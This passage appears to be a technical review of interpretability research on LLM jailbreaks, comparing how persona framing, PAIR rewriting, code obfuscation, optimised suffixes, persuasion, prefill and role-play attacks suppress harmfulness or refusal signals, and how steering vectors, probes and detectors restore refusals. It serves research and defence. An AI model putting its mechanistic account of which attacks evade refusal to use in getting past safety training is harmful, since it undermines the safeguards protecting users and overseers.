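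The test has two weaknesses. "No" correctly answers its question rather than refusing to respond, so the test is better evidence about the wording of refusals than about declining a task. Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of what each direction represents from the effect of where it was added. Still, the refusal direction's weak effect on the earlier tokens fits the idea that refusal takes shape later.

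Layer depth may also matter. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1 8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues' steering worked best at layers 9 and 11 of Llama 3, a closely related model. If the same pattern holds in Llama 3, part of the harmfulness direction's ability to cause refusals could come from its overlap with the refusal direction at those layers.

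### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues then calculated both scores for three kinds of jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasion, and prompt templates that wrap the request in a persona or scenario. Suffixes and templates generally produced negative refusal scores, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative.

An effect found only "in some cases" is a weak basis for a rule that persuasion hides the harm while suffixes and templates only block the refusal. The study's other results for persuasion and templates vary widely between models. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that labels a prompt harmful when its harmfulness score is positive, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is also the share that kept a positive score. For suffixes, that share was at least 91% in every model. For persuasion,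 it was 41.6% in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. For templates, it was 100% in both Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2.

The detector's harmful centre included some extra examples, so its scores do not exactly match those in the main analysis. Most of the successful persuasion prompts still fell on the harmful side in two of the three models. In Qwen2, templates lost the harm signal more often than persuasion did, the reverse of the rule. Only the result for suffixes is consistent enough to describe the whole family.

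### Persona, rewriting and code

Chua and colleagues studied three other attacks, mainly on Llama-3.1 8B, with a second analysis on Qwen2.5 7B. DAN is a type of persona framing, PAIR has a second model rewrite the request until the attack succeeds, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. They calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then projected successful jailbreaks onto both directions. At layer 27 of the Llama model, the projections differed between the three attacks.

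| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | Active | Suppressed |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed, below harmless prompts | Active |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona framing is consistent with a model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse. Code-obfuscated requests look almost like harmless ones on both measures. Semantic rewriting (PAIR) is surprising because the refusal signal stays active and the model still complies. This result, from Chua and colleagues' own map, contradicts their summary claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Their abstract more accurately says that jailbreaks suppress either refusal or harmfulness.

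He and colleagues' study of Llama-2 7B gives some independent support for this part of the grouping, because PAIR also left the main refusal head fully active. The refusal signal may therefore be present but outweighed, which would make PAIR an exception to the end-point criterion.

Another possibility is that the measurement is too close to the output. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 27 is outside the range where Arditi and colleagues searched for their direction. Chua and colleagues report that the patterns hold over a wide band of layers, so this is less of a concern.

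The low harm signal for PAIR is also questionable. The effect was strongest in the last few layers and in the first five, before the model has done much to combine the meanings of words. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal is low because the rewritten requests resemble educational questions, but an effect that early could also come from surface features, such as the word or punctuation mark that ends the prompt. Their descriptions of the Qwen2.5 result are also inconsistent. They report moderate to high projections on both signals for rewritten prompts in one passage, but a negative harm signal in both models in another. The evidence for the rewriting class therefore comes mostly from one attack on one model.

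Chua and colleagues also tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals as the model answered, using new directions built from the first 32 tokens of its responses. They derived the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. Both signals were strong during the answer with persona framing and rewriting, but the harm signal returned only partly with code obfuscation. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its response.

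By the time the harm signal returns, the harmful answer is part of the text the model is processing, and the new direction comes from that kind of text. The signal's return therefore doesn't mean that the model has belatedly recognised the request. The refusal result is less certain, because Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which favours finding a signal. For code obfuscation, the peak showed weak refusal activity at layer 27, while their averages across the late layers were negative. They did not test whether an earlier signal would have stopped the answer.

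### Sorting four prompts

Suppose four prompts all get a harmful answer to the same request. Two use persona framing, one uses persuasion and one uses rewriting. The scores below are invented, and they come from a single layer to keep the arithmetic short.

For persona prompt A, the activation at the end-of-instruction position has a cosine of 0.80 with the harmful centre and 0.55 with the harmless centre, so its harmfulness score is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. At the post-instruction position, the cosine is 0.50 with the refused centre and 0.70 with the accepted centre, so the refusal score is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. The other scores come from the same calculation.

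| Prompt | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.25 | −0.20 | Harm recognised, refusal lost |
| Persona B | 0.02 | −0.25 | Harm recognised, refusal lost |
| Persuasion | −0.15 | −0.18 | Both lost |
| Rewriting | −0.10 | 0.12 | Harm lost, refusal present |

The end-point criterion would group the first three prompts together and leave out the fourth. Using both scores separates the persuasion prompt from the persona prompts.

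Persona B counts as harm recognised only because the dividing line is at zero. If the line were at 0.05, the same activations would place it with the persuasion prompt. Zhao and colleagues use zero because it assigns each activation to the nearer centre, but they acknowledge that the best threshold may be different. A classification that depends on thresholds should include the number of prompts that lie close to them.

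### If recognition feeds refusal

One study may report that all jailbreaks suppress refusal, and another that they fall into two types. These findings are compatible if the harm signal is an input to the refusal signal. Take a very simple model:

R = g × H

H is the strength of the harm signal, g is the share of it that reaches the refusal stage, and R = gH is the strength of the refusal signal. A plain harmful request might have H = 10 and g = 0.9, so that R = 9 and the model refuses. One attack lowers only H, to 2, and another lowers only g, to 0.18. Both reduce R to 1.8, so a researcher would need to measure H as well as R to put them in separate classes.

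The attacks would also need different repairs. Restoring H to 10 would stop the first attack but not the second, which never lowered H.

There is some evidence that the harm signal feeds the refusal signal. Adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals, and Zhao and colleagues speculate that models reason about refusal from the harm signal, though that signal may not always be enough. Such a link is compatible with the low cosine similarity between the two directions, because attention can read information along one direction at the end of the request and write it along another at the template tokens. To confirm the link, a researcher would need to show that raising the harm signal also raises the refusal signal, and that this effect disappears when the later tokens can't attend to the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues leave the role of attention to future work.

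The model above is too simple because it doesn't allow a weak harm signal to occur with a strong refusal signal. Refused harmless requests have that combination, and so does PAIR on Chua and colleagues' map. Refusal must depend on more than the harm signal, perhaps including words like "strangle" that often appear in harmful requests.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined the supposed link in role play, and had a better control for topic. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may also differ in subject and style. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless partner for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then put both into the same role-play wrapper and measured how much of the difference between them survived:

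retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without the wrapper, and d is the same difference with the wrapper. A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

In the late layers of three models, when role play turned a refusal into an answer, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the answer. This is consistent with a weakened link. However, retention at the template tokens was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, for wrapped requests that the models still refused. Most of the loss therefore comes with the wrapper whether or not the attack works, and a fairly small part is associated with success.

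They also added the missing difference back at the template tokens without changing the role-play prompt. This brought refusals up to 100% with the best settings. They built and tested the correction on the same requests, and treat this result as exploratory. In later experiments on held-out requests, similar corrections for individual parts of the wrapper also restored refusals, but not selectively. One raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The activations at the template tokens clearly influence refusal, but these corrections do not simply restore the missing information about harm.

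Chowdhury and colleagues say they found a pattern across positions but not the mechanism that carries a signal from one to the other. The Llama and Qwen comparisons also had a confound, because the plain requests came with a short system message and the role-play versions did not. Gemma showed the same pattern without a system message, which its template doesn't accept.

### Where the measurement is taken

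Early evidence suggested that jailbreaks leave harm recognition intact. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna-13B, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and found that it separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% under a manual jailbreak that worked about half the time and under an optimised suffix that nearly always worked. The paper concluded that the model must have complied for some reason other than a failure to recognise harm.

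Later work found that some jailbreaks do suppress the harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues report this for two of their three attacks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end-of-instruction position, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B.

Studies of the same attack may disagree partly because some measure the harm signal before the added text and others after it. Later text can't change a token's activation, so a suffix can't affect a measurement taken at the last word of the original request, however well the attack works. Finding that the harm signal survives is evidence about the attack only if the measurement comes after the suffix.

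In a prefill attack, the attacker's text comes after the entire prompt, so it can't change any signal in the prompt. The same limit applies in part to the role-play result, because some of the wrapper comes after the request and can't have influenced the request tokens, where Chowdhury and colleagues found high retention. They note that the two sets of tokens receive different context. The finding that recognition survives at the request is therefore partly a result of where they looked, although the text before the request could still have weakened recognition there.

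Zhao and colleagues' result for suffixes is stronger on this point. A suffix is part of the user's message, so it comes before the end-of-instruction position or ends on it, and could have changed the activation there. The harmfulness score still stayed positive at least 91% of the time, so the claim that recognition survives suffixes does not seem to be an artefact of where the activation was measured.

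The studies also differ in what they measured. *Representation Engineering* measured how often a classifier was right, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* measured how strong the signal was. In the earlier worked example, a jailbreak lowered a harmful request's projection from 6.4 to 3, against a harmless average of 1.4. A classifier with a threshold of 2 would label the request as harmful both before and after, so its accuracy would not change even though the distance from the harmless average fell from 5 to 1.6. Both results for Vicuna could therefore be correct, with the harm signal much weaker but still strong enough for a classifier to detect.

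Amplifying what remains of the harmfulness signal can restore many refusals. With the suffix in place, Vicuna refused 16% of harmful requests. Amplifying the signal, with a method that responds to whether it is already present, raised this to 83% and reduced the share of harmless requests that the model followed only from 98% to 92%. In the simple model above, a larger H can compensate for a low g.

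This doesn't seem to work for every attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports adding a harm direction at every token of the answer to counter the prefill attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The best settings restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Using the same representation, the researchers detected every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. A signal can therefore identify harmful requests reliably without being a good way to control refusal. Unlike the Vicuna experiment, this one added the direction to both harmful and harmless requests.

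### Techniques or single prompts

Studies usually report these classes by technique, as in "persona framing keeps the harm signal". But the two studies that compared attack types on both signals each covered only three types, which may not represent their families. PAIR, for example, is an automated procedure that can produce many kinds of rewriting, including persuasion and fiction. Zhao and colleagues' templates included persona prompts, which kept a positive harmfulness score in both Llama models, as DAN did in Chua and colleagues' study. In Qwen2, about half of the templates kept a positive score.

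Even a single prompt may work through more than one mechanism. Chowdhury and colleagues divided their role-play wrappers into parts and looked for the components of Llama-3.1 8B most responsible for each part's effect. Three attention heads in layer 15 were the most influential for the fictional scenario. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. The MLP in layer 10 had the largest effect for the instructions about how to respond, and a similar replacement there cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. A taxonomy by technique would classify both parts together as one role-play attack.

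The topic of the request can also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other types, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test on requests from that category, subtracting its own direction changed the answer to "No" in every case, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in only 32%. A general harmfulness score could therefore be low because the general direction represents the requested type of harm poorly. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare each jailbreak with the same request asked plainly.

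The two-signal criterion therefore works better for classifying single prompts on a particular model than for classifying whole techniques. Researchers could classify each successful prompt and then report what share of a technique's successes falls in each class. In the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, suffixes would probably fall into one class and persuasion prompts into at least two.

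## Grouping by whether one remedy or one detector works across types

Researchers can also group jailbreaks by testing whether a remedy or detector that works on one attack also works on another. If it does, the two attacks belong together. They don't first have to decide which signal each attack suppresses. This approach appeals to people who build safeguards, because each group would contain the attacks that one safeguard covers.

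Remedies and detectors are different tests, however. A remedy changes the model's activations so that the model refuses a jailbroken request, while a detector only reads them to predict something about the prompt. One study found that remedies transfer between almost all the attacks it tried, and another found that detectors mostly do not.

### One attack's vector against another attack

Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery tested remedies for jailbreaks in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a 2024 preprint that appeared in a longer version at the EACL conference in 2026. The 2026 version covers 26 jailbreak types, 352 harmful requests and seven open chat models. Many of the attacks worked on four of the models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). Most failed on the other three, all Llama models, so the results for each Llama model come from only two or three attacks.

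For each jailbreak type j, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v_j = average of [ x(request with jailbreak j) − x(same request alone) ]

Here x is the middle-layer activation at the end of the instruction. They built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked on the given model, which left 12 to 14 types for each of the four main models. These included persona framing, rules against the usual refusal phrases, harmful requests placed among harmless tasks, and optimised suffixes. They left out two text encodings and multi-turn conversations, so the results don't cover those attacks.

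The jailbreak vectors all had positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. These values are high, but they might arise only because each vector compares a modified prompt with a plain one. Ball and colleagues therefore made two control vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely stopped the models from refusing, and one from comparing happy statements with sad ones. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to one another, although the difference was smaller in MPT.

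Many jailbreaks add a long set of instructions to the request, but neither control does. The dataset contained a better control, a version of the refusal-suppression prompt with its rules reversed so that the model was free to apologise and decline. It is similar in length and format to the original prompt, and it succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests in every model. Ball and colleagues did not report a vector for it.

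To test whether a remedy for one type works on the others, they took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one type's vector at every token. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and used a random vector of that length for comparison. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that still worked afterwards.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
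|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

These averages include each vector's effect on its own type, so they slightly overstate how well the vectors work on other types. Still, no vector in the four main models left more than 14% of the attacks working on average. The vector from optimised suffixes also stopped attacks written in ordinary language. The 2024 version adds that vectors transferred between attacks based on competing objectives and attacks based on mismatched generalisation, the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken*.

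The random vector sometimes reduced attack success by breaking the model's output. In Vicuna 13B, one attack's success rate fell to 0% because the model produced only a line break. Most of the jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal instead, so the table probably understates their advantage over the random vector.

When Ball and colleagues instead added the vectors to plain harmful requests, the four main models gave harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The vectors can therefore cause or prevent harmful answers, which is stronger evidence than their geometric similarity.

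### From pairs to groups

For some pairs of attacks, the result depends heavily on which attack the vector comes from, which the averages don't show. In Vicuna 7B, the vector from an attack that places the harmful request among harmless tasks left a persona attack working on 35% of its prompts, while the persona vector stopped the other attack every time. In MPT, the vector from one encyclopedia-style prompt left 55% of a style-restriction attack's successes in place, while the style-restriction vector left only 10% of the encyclopedia-style ones. Each figure comes from just 20 prompts, but the gaps amount to seven and nine prompts.

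A remedy developed for jailbreak type A may also work on type B, while one developed for B fails on A. This one-way transfer isn't enough to group A with B, because two types in the same group must belong with each other. Researchers could require transfer in both directions and set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks after the remedy is applied, but the groups would then depend on the maximum they chose.

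More often in these data, a remedy or detector developed for one type of jailbreak works on nearly all the others, which puts nearly every attack in one group. That would be a useful discovery if the remedy is specific to jailbreaks, but we would learn very little about the attacks if it makes a model refuse almost anything.

### What the vectors restore

Ball and colleagues obtained a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites. In every main model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this vector, so subtracting a jailbreak vector adds back some of the harmfulness vector. To test how much this matters, they removed the component along the harmfulness vector from each jailbreak vector.

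The similarity between the vectors fell only slightly, but the remedy became much weaker in most models. In Vicuna 13B, 48% of the attacks still worked, compared with 66% for a random vector, so the remedy had lost most of its advantage over a random vector. MPT barely changed. The paper's summary lists 35.4% for both Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.2 3B, but its detailed results for Llama-3 8B average 18.8%, which is the figure in the table above.

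Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors left most of their similarity intact but eliminated much of the remedy's effect. Similarity between the vectors is therefore a poor guide to why the remedy transfers. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is the main shared mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one.

Despite its name, the harmfulness vector could reflect refusal to a large extent, because Ball and colleagues measured it at the tag that closes the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found activations linked to the decision to refuse. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeated the measurement with an average over all the tokens. The drop in harmfulness was then smaller in every model except MPT.

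The size of the drop also did not match how well an attack worked. Two of the attacks with the largest drops hid the request, one among harmless tasks and the other in a set of writing exercises. The writing-exercise attack succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests in the four main models, while a persona attack on Qwen succeeded on 96% with a smaller drop. The 2024 version describes the study as correlational and leaves open whether losing the harmfulness signal causes jailbreaks to succeed. The later removal test shows that the harmfulness component matters to the remedy, but not that the attacks work by suppressing it.

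### Probes that miss a new attack

Kirch and colleagues looked for features that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested Gemma 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. That makes 10,500 prompts. They report 10,800, which would be right if they also counted the 300 plain requests.

Their probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. One probe was linear and the other two were small neural networks. When the training data included every attack method, the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed with over 80% accuracy in the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% in Gemma and Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

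Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained the probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Accuracy on the attack left out of training was often worse than guessing and typically averaged under 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%. All three kinds of probe did consistently better on Ministral than on the other models. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt, and that there is no universal feature simple enough for current probes to find.

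Another explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the attacks instead of what made them succeed. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of attempts from two attacks, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. Half of all attempts succeed, so the data are balanced. A probe that predicts success for the first attack and failure for the second will be right 90% of the time, but it will have no information about why either works and will be useless on a third attack. Preventing this requires balancing successes and failures within each attack, not just across the whole dataset.

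The probes also had few successful attacks to learn from in some models. The best attack on Llama-3.2 3B worked on about 42 of the 300 requests (14%), and the median attack worked on 2%. On Ministral, the best attack worked on more than 90% and the median on 26%. Kirch and colleagues link the probes' better results on Ministral to the model's lack of explicit safety training, but having more successful examples could also explain them.

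They tested whether the features were causal by changing the activations on 100 plain harmful requests until a probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. They chose settings that preserved performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The changes guided by one of the non-linear probes had the largest effects, nearly doubling the rate of harmful answers in one direction and reducing it in the other. The changes guided by a linear probe had smaller effects.

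Probes trained on jailbreak attempts could guide a remedy even for these requests, which contained no jailbreak. But the same kind of probe often detected new jailbreaks poorly, so a feature can evidently control whether a model complies without capturing what different attacks have in common.

### Why a remedy can transfer when a detector does not

Suppose an activation has three numbers: the strength of the refusal signal, a trace of role play and a trace of an optimised suffix. The model refuses when the first number is above 5.

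| Input | Activation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (9, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| Harmful role play | (2, 6, 0) | Answers |
| Harmful request with a suffix | (2, 0, 6) | Answers |
| Harmless role play | (1, 6, 0) | Answers |

The jailbreak vector for role play is (2, 6, 0) − (9, 0, 0) = (−7, 6, 0), and the one for the suffix is (−7, 0, 6). Their cosine similarity is 49/85, or about 0.58, which is within the range that Ball and colleagues report.

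Subtracting the role-play vector from the suffix prompt gives (9, −6, 6), and the model refuses. The remedy transfers because it adds 7 to the refusal signal, regardless of what lowered it. The result would be the same even if role play had weakened the recognition of harm while the suffix had drawn attention away from the request.

A detector doesn't have this advantage. If it learned to recognise role play from the second number, it would miss the suffix. If it used the low refusal signal, which is what the two attacks share, it would catch both but also flag harmless requests, which have a low refusal signal too.

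The example doesn't fully explain Kirch and colleagues' result. Their probes compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and both kinds contained harmful requests. A failed role-play prompt might have the activation (8, 6, 0), which differs from the successful one only in the refusal signal. If every jailbreak succeeds by lowering that same signal, a probe that learned this difference from role-play prompts should also work on other types, such as suffixes.

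Either the probes relied on other cues that fitted the training attacks, or no single signal at the last token predicts success for all of them. Other cues were probably available, because the 2024 version of Ball and colleagues' study found that activation shifts clustered by jailbreak type, even for suffixes whose text differed for each request. In the Vicuna models, the shifts for persona attacks were also close together, as were those for fictional attacks. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about the kind of attack, in addition to the component that the vectors share.

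To decide between these explanations, researchers could measure how well the projection on the refusal direction separates successes from failures within each attack, without training a probe on jailbreaks.

### Harmless prompts in the same format

To distinguish a shared mechanism from a general push towards refusal, researchers could put harmless requests into the same jailbreak format as a control, subtract the same vector and count the refusals. In the three-number example, harmless role play becomes (1, 6, 0) − (−7, 6, 0) = (8, 0, 0), so the model refuses a request it should answer.

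Ball and colleagues did not report this control, but they did test general ability on MMLU after subtracting the vectors. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen. The remedy also stopped almost every attack in Qwen, so at least some of that success came with a large drop in MMLU accuracy.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that MMLU's multiple-choice format suppresses refusal, so MMLU could easily miss an increase in refusals. A model could keep most of its MMLU score and still refuse a harmless request for a story.

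Subtracting a jailbreak vector may make a model refuse harmless questions, because it adds some of the harmfulness vector. Adding that vector to harmless questions made Vicuna 13B refuse to name online gardening communities. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrections for role play also caused refusals of harmless questions.

Passing the control would make the functional grouping much more credible, although two attacks could still share a remedy without sharing a route.

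### Jailbreaks that add an image

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing the missing control in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They examined harmful requests that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, become more likely to answer when an image accompanies them. Their main experiments used LLaVA-1.5 7B, ShareGPT4V 7B and InternVL-Chat 19B.

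They defined a jailbreak direction d by comparing successful attacks with refused ones, and then measured how far the image moves a request along it:

d = (mean of successful attacks − mean of refused attacks), scaled to length 1

s = [ x(request with image) − x(request alone) ] · d

This compares successes with failures, as Kirch and colleagues did, but uses a difference in means instead of a trained probe. For each model, 50 successful and 50 refused examples from one dataset, HADES, were enough to estimate the direction.

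The direction worked as a detector on other data. In LLaVA's middle and later layers, it separated successful attacks from refused ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in five sets of requests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal, so guessing gives 0.5.

The direction d also worked as a remedy. Wei and colleagues subtracted the component s × d when the cosine similarity between the image's shift and d exceeded 0.2. They used the same d for every row below.

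| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 7B | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated image with harmful keywords | 84.9 | 12.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, same image type | 81.4 | 11.7 |
| RedTeam2K, same image type | 49.8 | 21.9 |
| HADES, harm shown only in the image | 67.0 | 35.3 |
| Rotated, mirrored or encoded images | 63.7 to 68.4 | 9.0 to 9.6 |
| Images optimised against the model | 76.1 | 11.3 |
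| Shuffled text and images | 85.2 | 14.9 |

The attack methods in the last three rows were not used to estimate the direction. Their requests come from the HADES collection, although Wei and colleagues removed the requests used in the 100 examples. All the attacks add an image, so they are a much narrower set than Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods. The remedy acts on the shift that an image causes, so it can't address text-only jailbreaks.

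The shift was typically below 0.1 for harmless inputs, against more than 0.3 for successful attacks, so the remedy usually did not alter harmless inputs. LLaVA's scores on two general benchmarks did not change, and a third fell from 32.1 to 31.6. These results are better evidence of a specific remedy than Ball and colleagues' MMLU results. However, the benchmarks mostly contain ordinary images and diagrams, so the exact control would pair harmless requests with the attacks' keyword images or mirrored pictures.

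Comparing remedies can also help identify which signal an attack suppresses. An earlier defence, ShiftDC, removes the part of the image's shift that lies along a direction from harmful to harmless text. It reduced the success rate of the first attack in the table only from 84.9% to 72.9%, far less than the defence based on the jailbreak direction did. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In ShareGPT4V, though, ShiftDC reduced the same attack's success rate from 71.7% to 26.5%, so restoring the harm signal seems to matter more in that model.

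### Detectors that recognise the prompt

Some detectors have the easier task of detecting whether a prompt is a jailbreak at all. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers on activations from eight models to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones. The classifiers did well in every model, often from the early layers onwards.

This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks, because three of the models were base models, which have no refusal training for a jailbreak to defeat. A signal that appears in those models can't come from the failure of refusal. It more likely reflects the wording of jailbreak prompts, with their personas and instructions to ignore rules. Kadali and Papalexakis do not treat a layer's ability to separate the prompts as evidence that it causes jailbreaks.

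They also used the detector as a remedy, in a version of Llama-3.1 8B from which someone had already removed the refusal behaviour. When the classifier for a layer gave a probability above 0.7 that the prompt was a jailbreak, the model skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign prompts working normally. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks.

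Kadali and Papalexakis counted a defence as successful if the model refused or if its answer was incoherent, repetitive or cut off. The remedy can therefore work on many attacks by disrupting the answer, without restoring anything that the attacks had suppressed. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role play, even though the training data contained many prompts of that kind.

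The test prompts were new but came from attack families already in the training dataset. The jailbreaks in both sets came from the same public collection, and neither set included optimised suffixes or PAIR. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure how the method would perform on an unfamiliar family, a harder test that Kirch and colleagues' probes mostly failed.

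## Whether "the same representation" is well defined

Every criterion so far needs a way to tell whether two jailbreaks change the same thing inside a model. Researchers can measure the angle between two directions, add each one and compare what the model does, remove one and check which effects remain, or break activations into smaller parts and look for overlap. These tests can give different results for the same directions, so the number of classes depends partly on the test.

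### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, applied several of these tests to one set of refusals. They did not study jailbreaks, but their work is relevant because grouping jailbreaks by the loss of "the" refusal direction assumes there is only one. Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. For example, a request can be incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person with a body.

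They used four public benchmarks to assemble eleven types of request that a model should decline. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's abilities, two are unclear or unanswerable, and one comes from a benchmark on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For each type, they computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 requests of that type and 32 harmless ones.

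In Gemma, the cosine similarity between these directions ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and the over-refusal benchmark) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Values of 0.4 to 0.6 were typical, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are geometrically distinct. But the jailbreak vectors in the previous section had average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66, which Ball and colleagues took as a sign that the vectors were similar.

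### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Both readings can be reasonable because they use different baselines. One baseline is chance. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 is then about 32 standard deviations above chance. Against this baseline, almost any two directions that researchers extract from a model will look related.

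Another baseline comes from computing the same direction repeatedly. When Joad and colleagues computed the direction for one type of refusal several times from different prompts, the results had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. By this standard, even the cosine of 0.92 between the hate speech and crime directions is a real difference.

Neither baseline allows for the fact that the directions share a starting point. Ten of the eleven refusal directions subtract the average of prompts from the same harmless pool, and every jailbreak vector subtracts the plain requests. Suppose two directions are

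r₁ = s + t₁  and  r₂ = s + t₂

where s is a shared part, t₁ and t₂ are specific to each direction, and all three have length 1 and are at right angles. Then r₁ · r₂ = 1, each direction has length √2, and their cosine is 1/2.

The shared part s might be a common refusal mechanism, or it might come from comparing both types of prompt with the same harmless prompts. If the average activations of the two types and the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The arrows from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5. Two types that are no closer to each other than to the harmless prompts would therefore get the same score as two types that share a substantial mechanism.

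A better baseline for a jailbreak vector is the vector produced by some other change to the same prompts, such as Ball and colleagues' Italian translations. For refusal directions, the equivalent would be the direction found by comparing a distinctive but harmless group, such as requests for recipes, with the same harmless pool.

Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but multiplying the first coordinate by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, which rescales each coordinate. *EmoRSS* (2026), which addresses over-refusal of emotional requests, trains its refusal probe on standardised activations and then converts the direction back to the original coordinates, where it points a different way. Cosines from studies that use different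 scales are therefore not directly comparable.

### Counting the classes

Even with an agreed scale, someone has to choose how similar two directions must be to count as the same. The table applies four thresholds to Joad and colleagues' cosines for the eleven directions. A direction joins a class in the middle column if it passes the threshold with at least one member, and in the last column only if it passes with every member.

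| Minimum cosine | Classes if one match is enough | Fewest classes if every pair must match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 reduces the number of classes in the middle column from seven to one. The rule for joining a class matters just as much. At 0.70, if a direction can join by matching just one member, the over-refusal direction and the direction for unsupported requests end up in the same class. Their cosine is only 0.10, but they are linked by a chain of three other directions, each similar enough to the next.

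Joad and colleagues instead used a standard clustering method, and two clusters scored best on a measure of separation. One contains the six safety types and the over-refusal type, and the other contains the four types where the task is impossible or unclear. This division is sensible, but it is one of several that the same numbers support.

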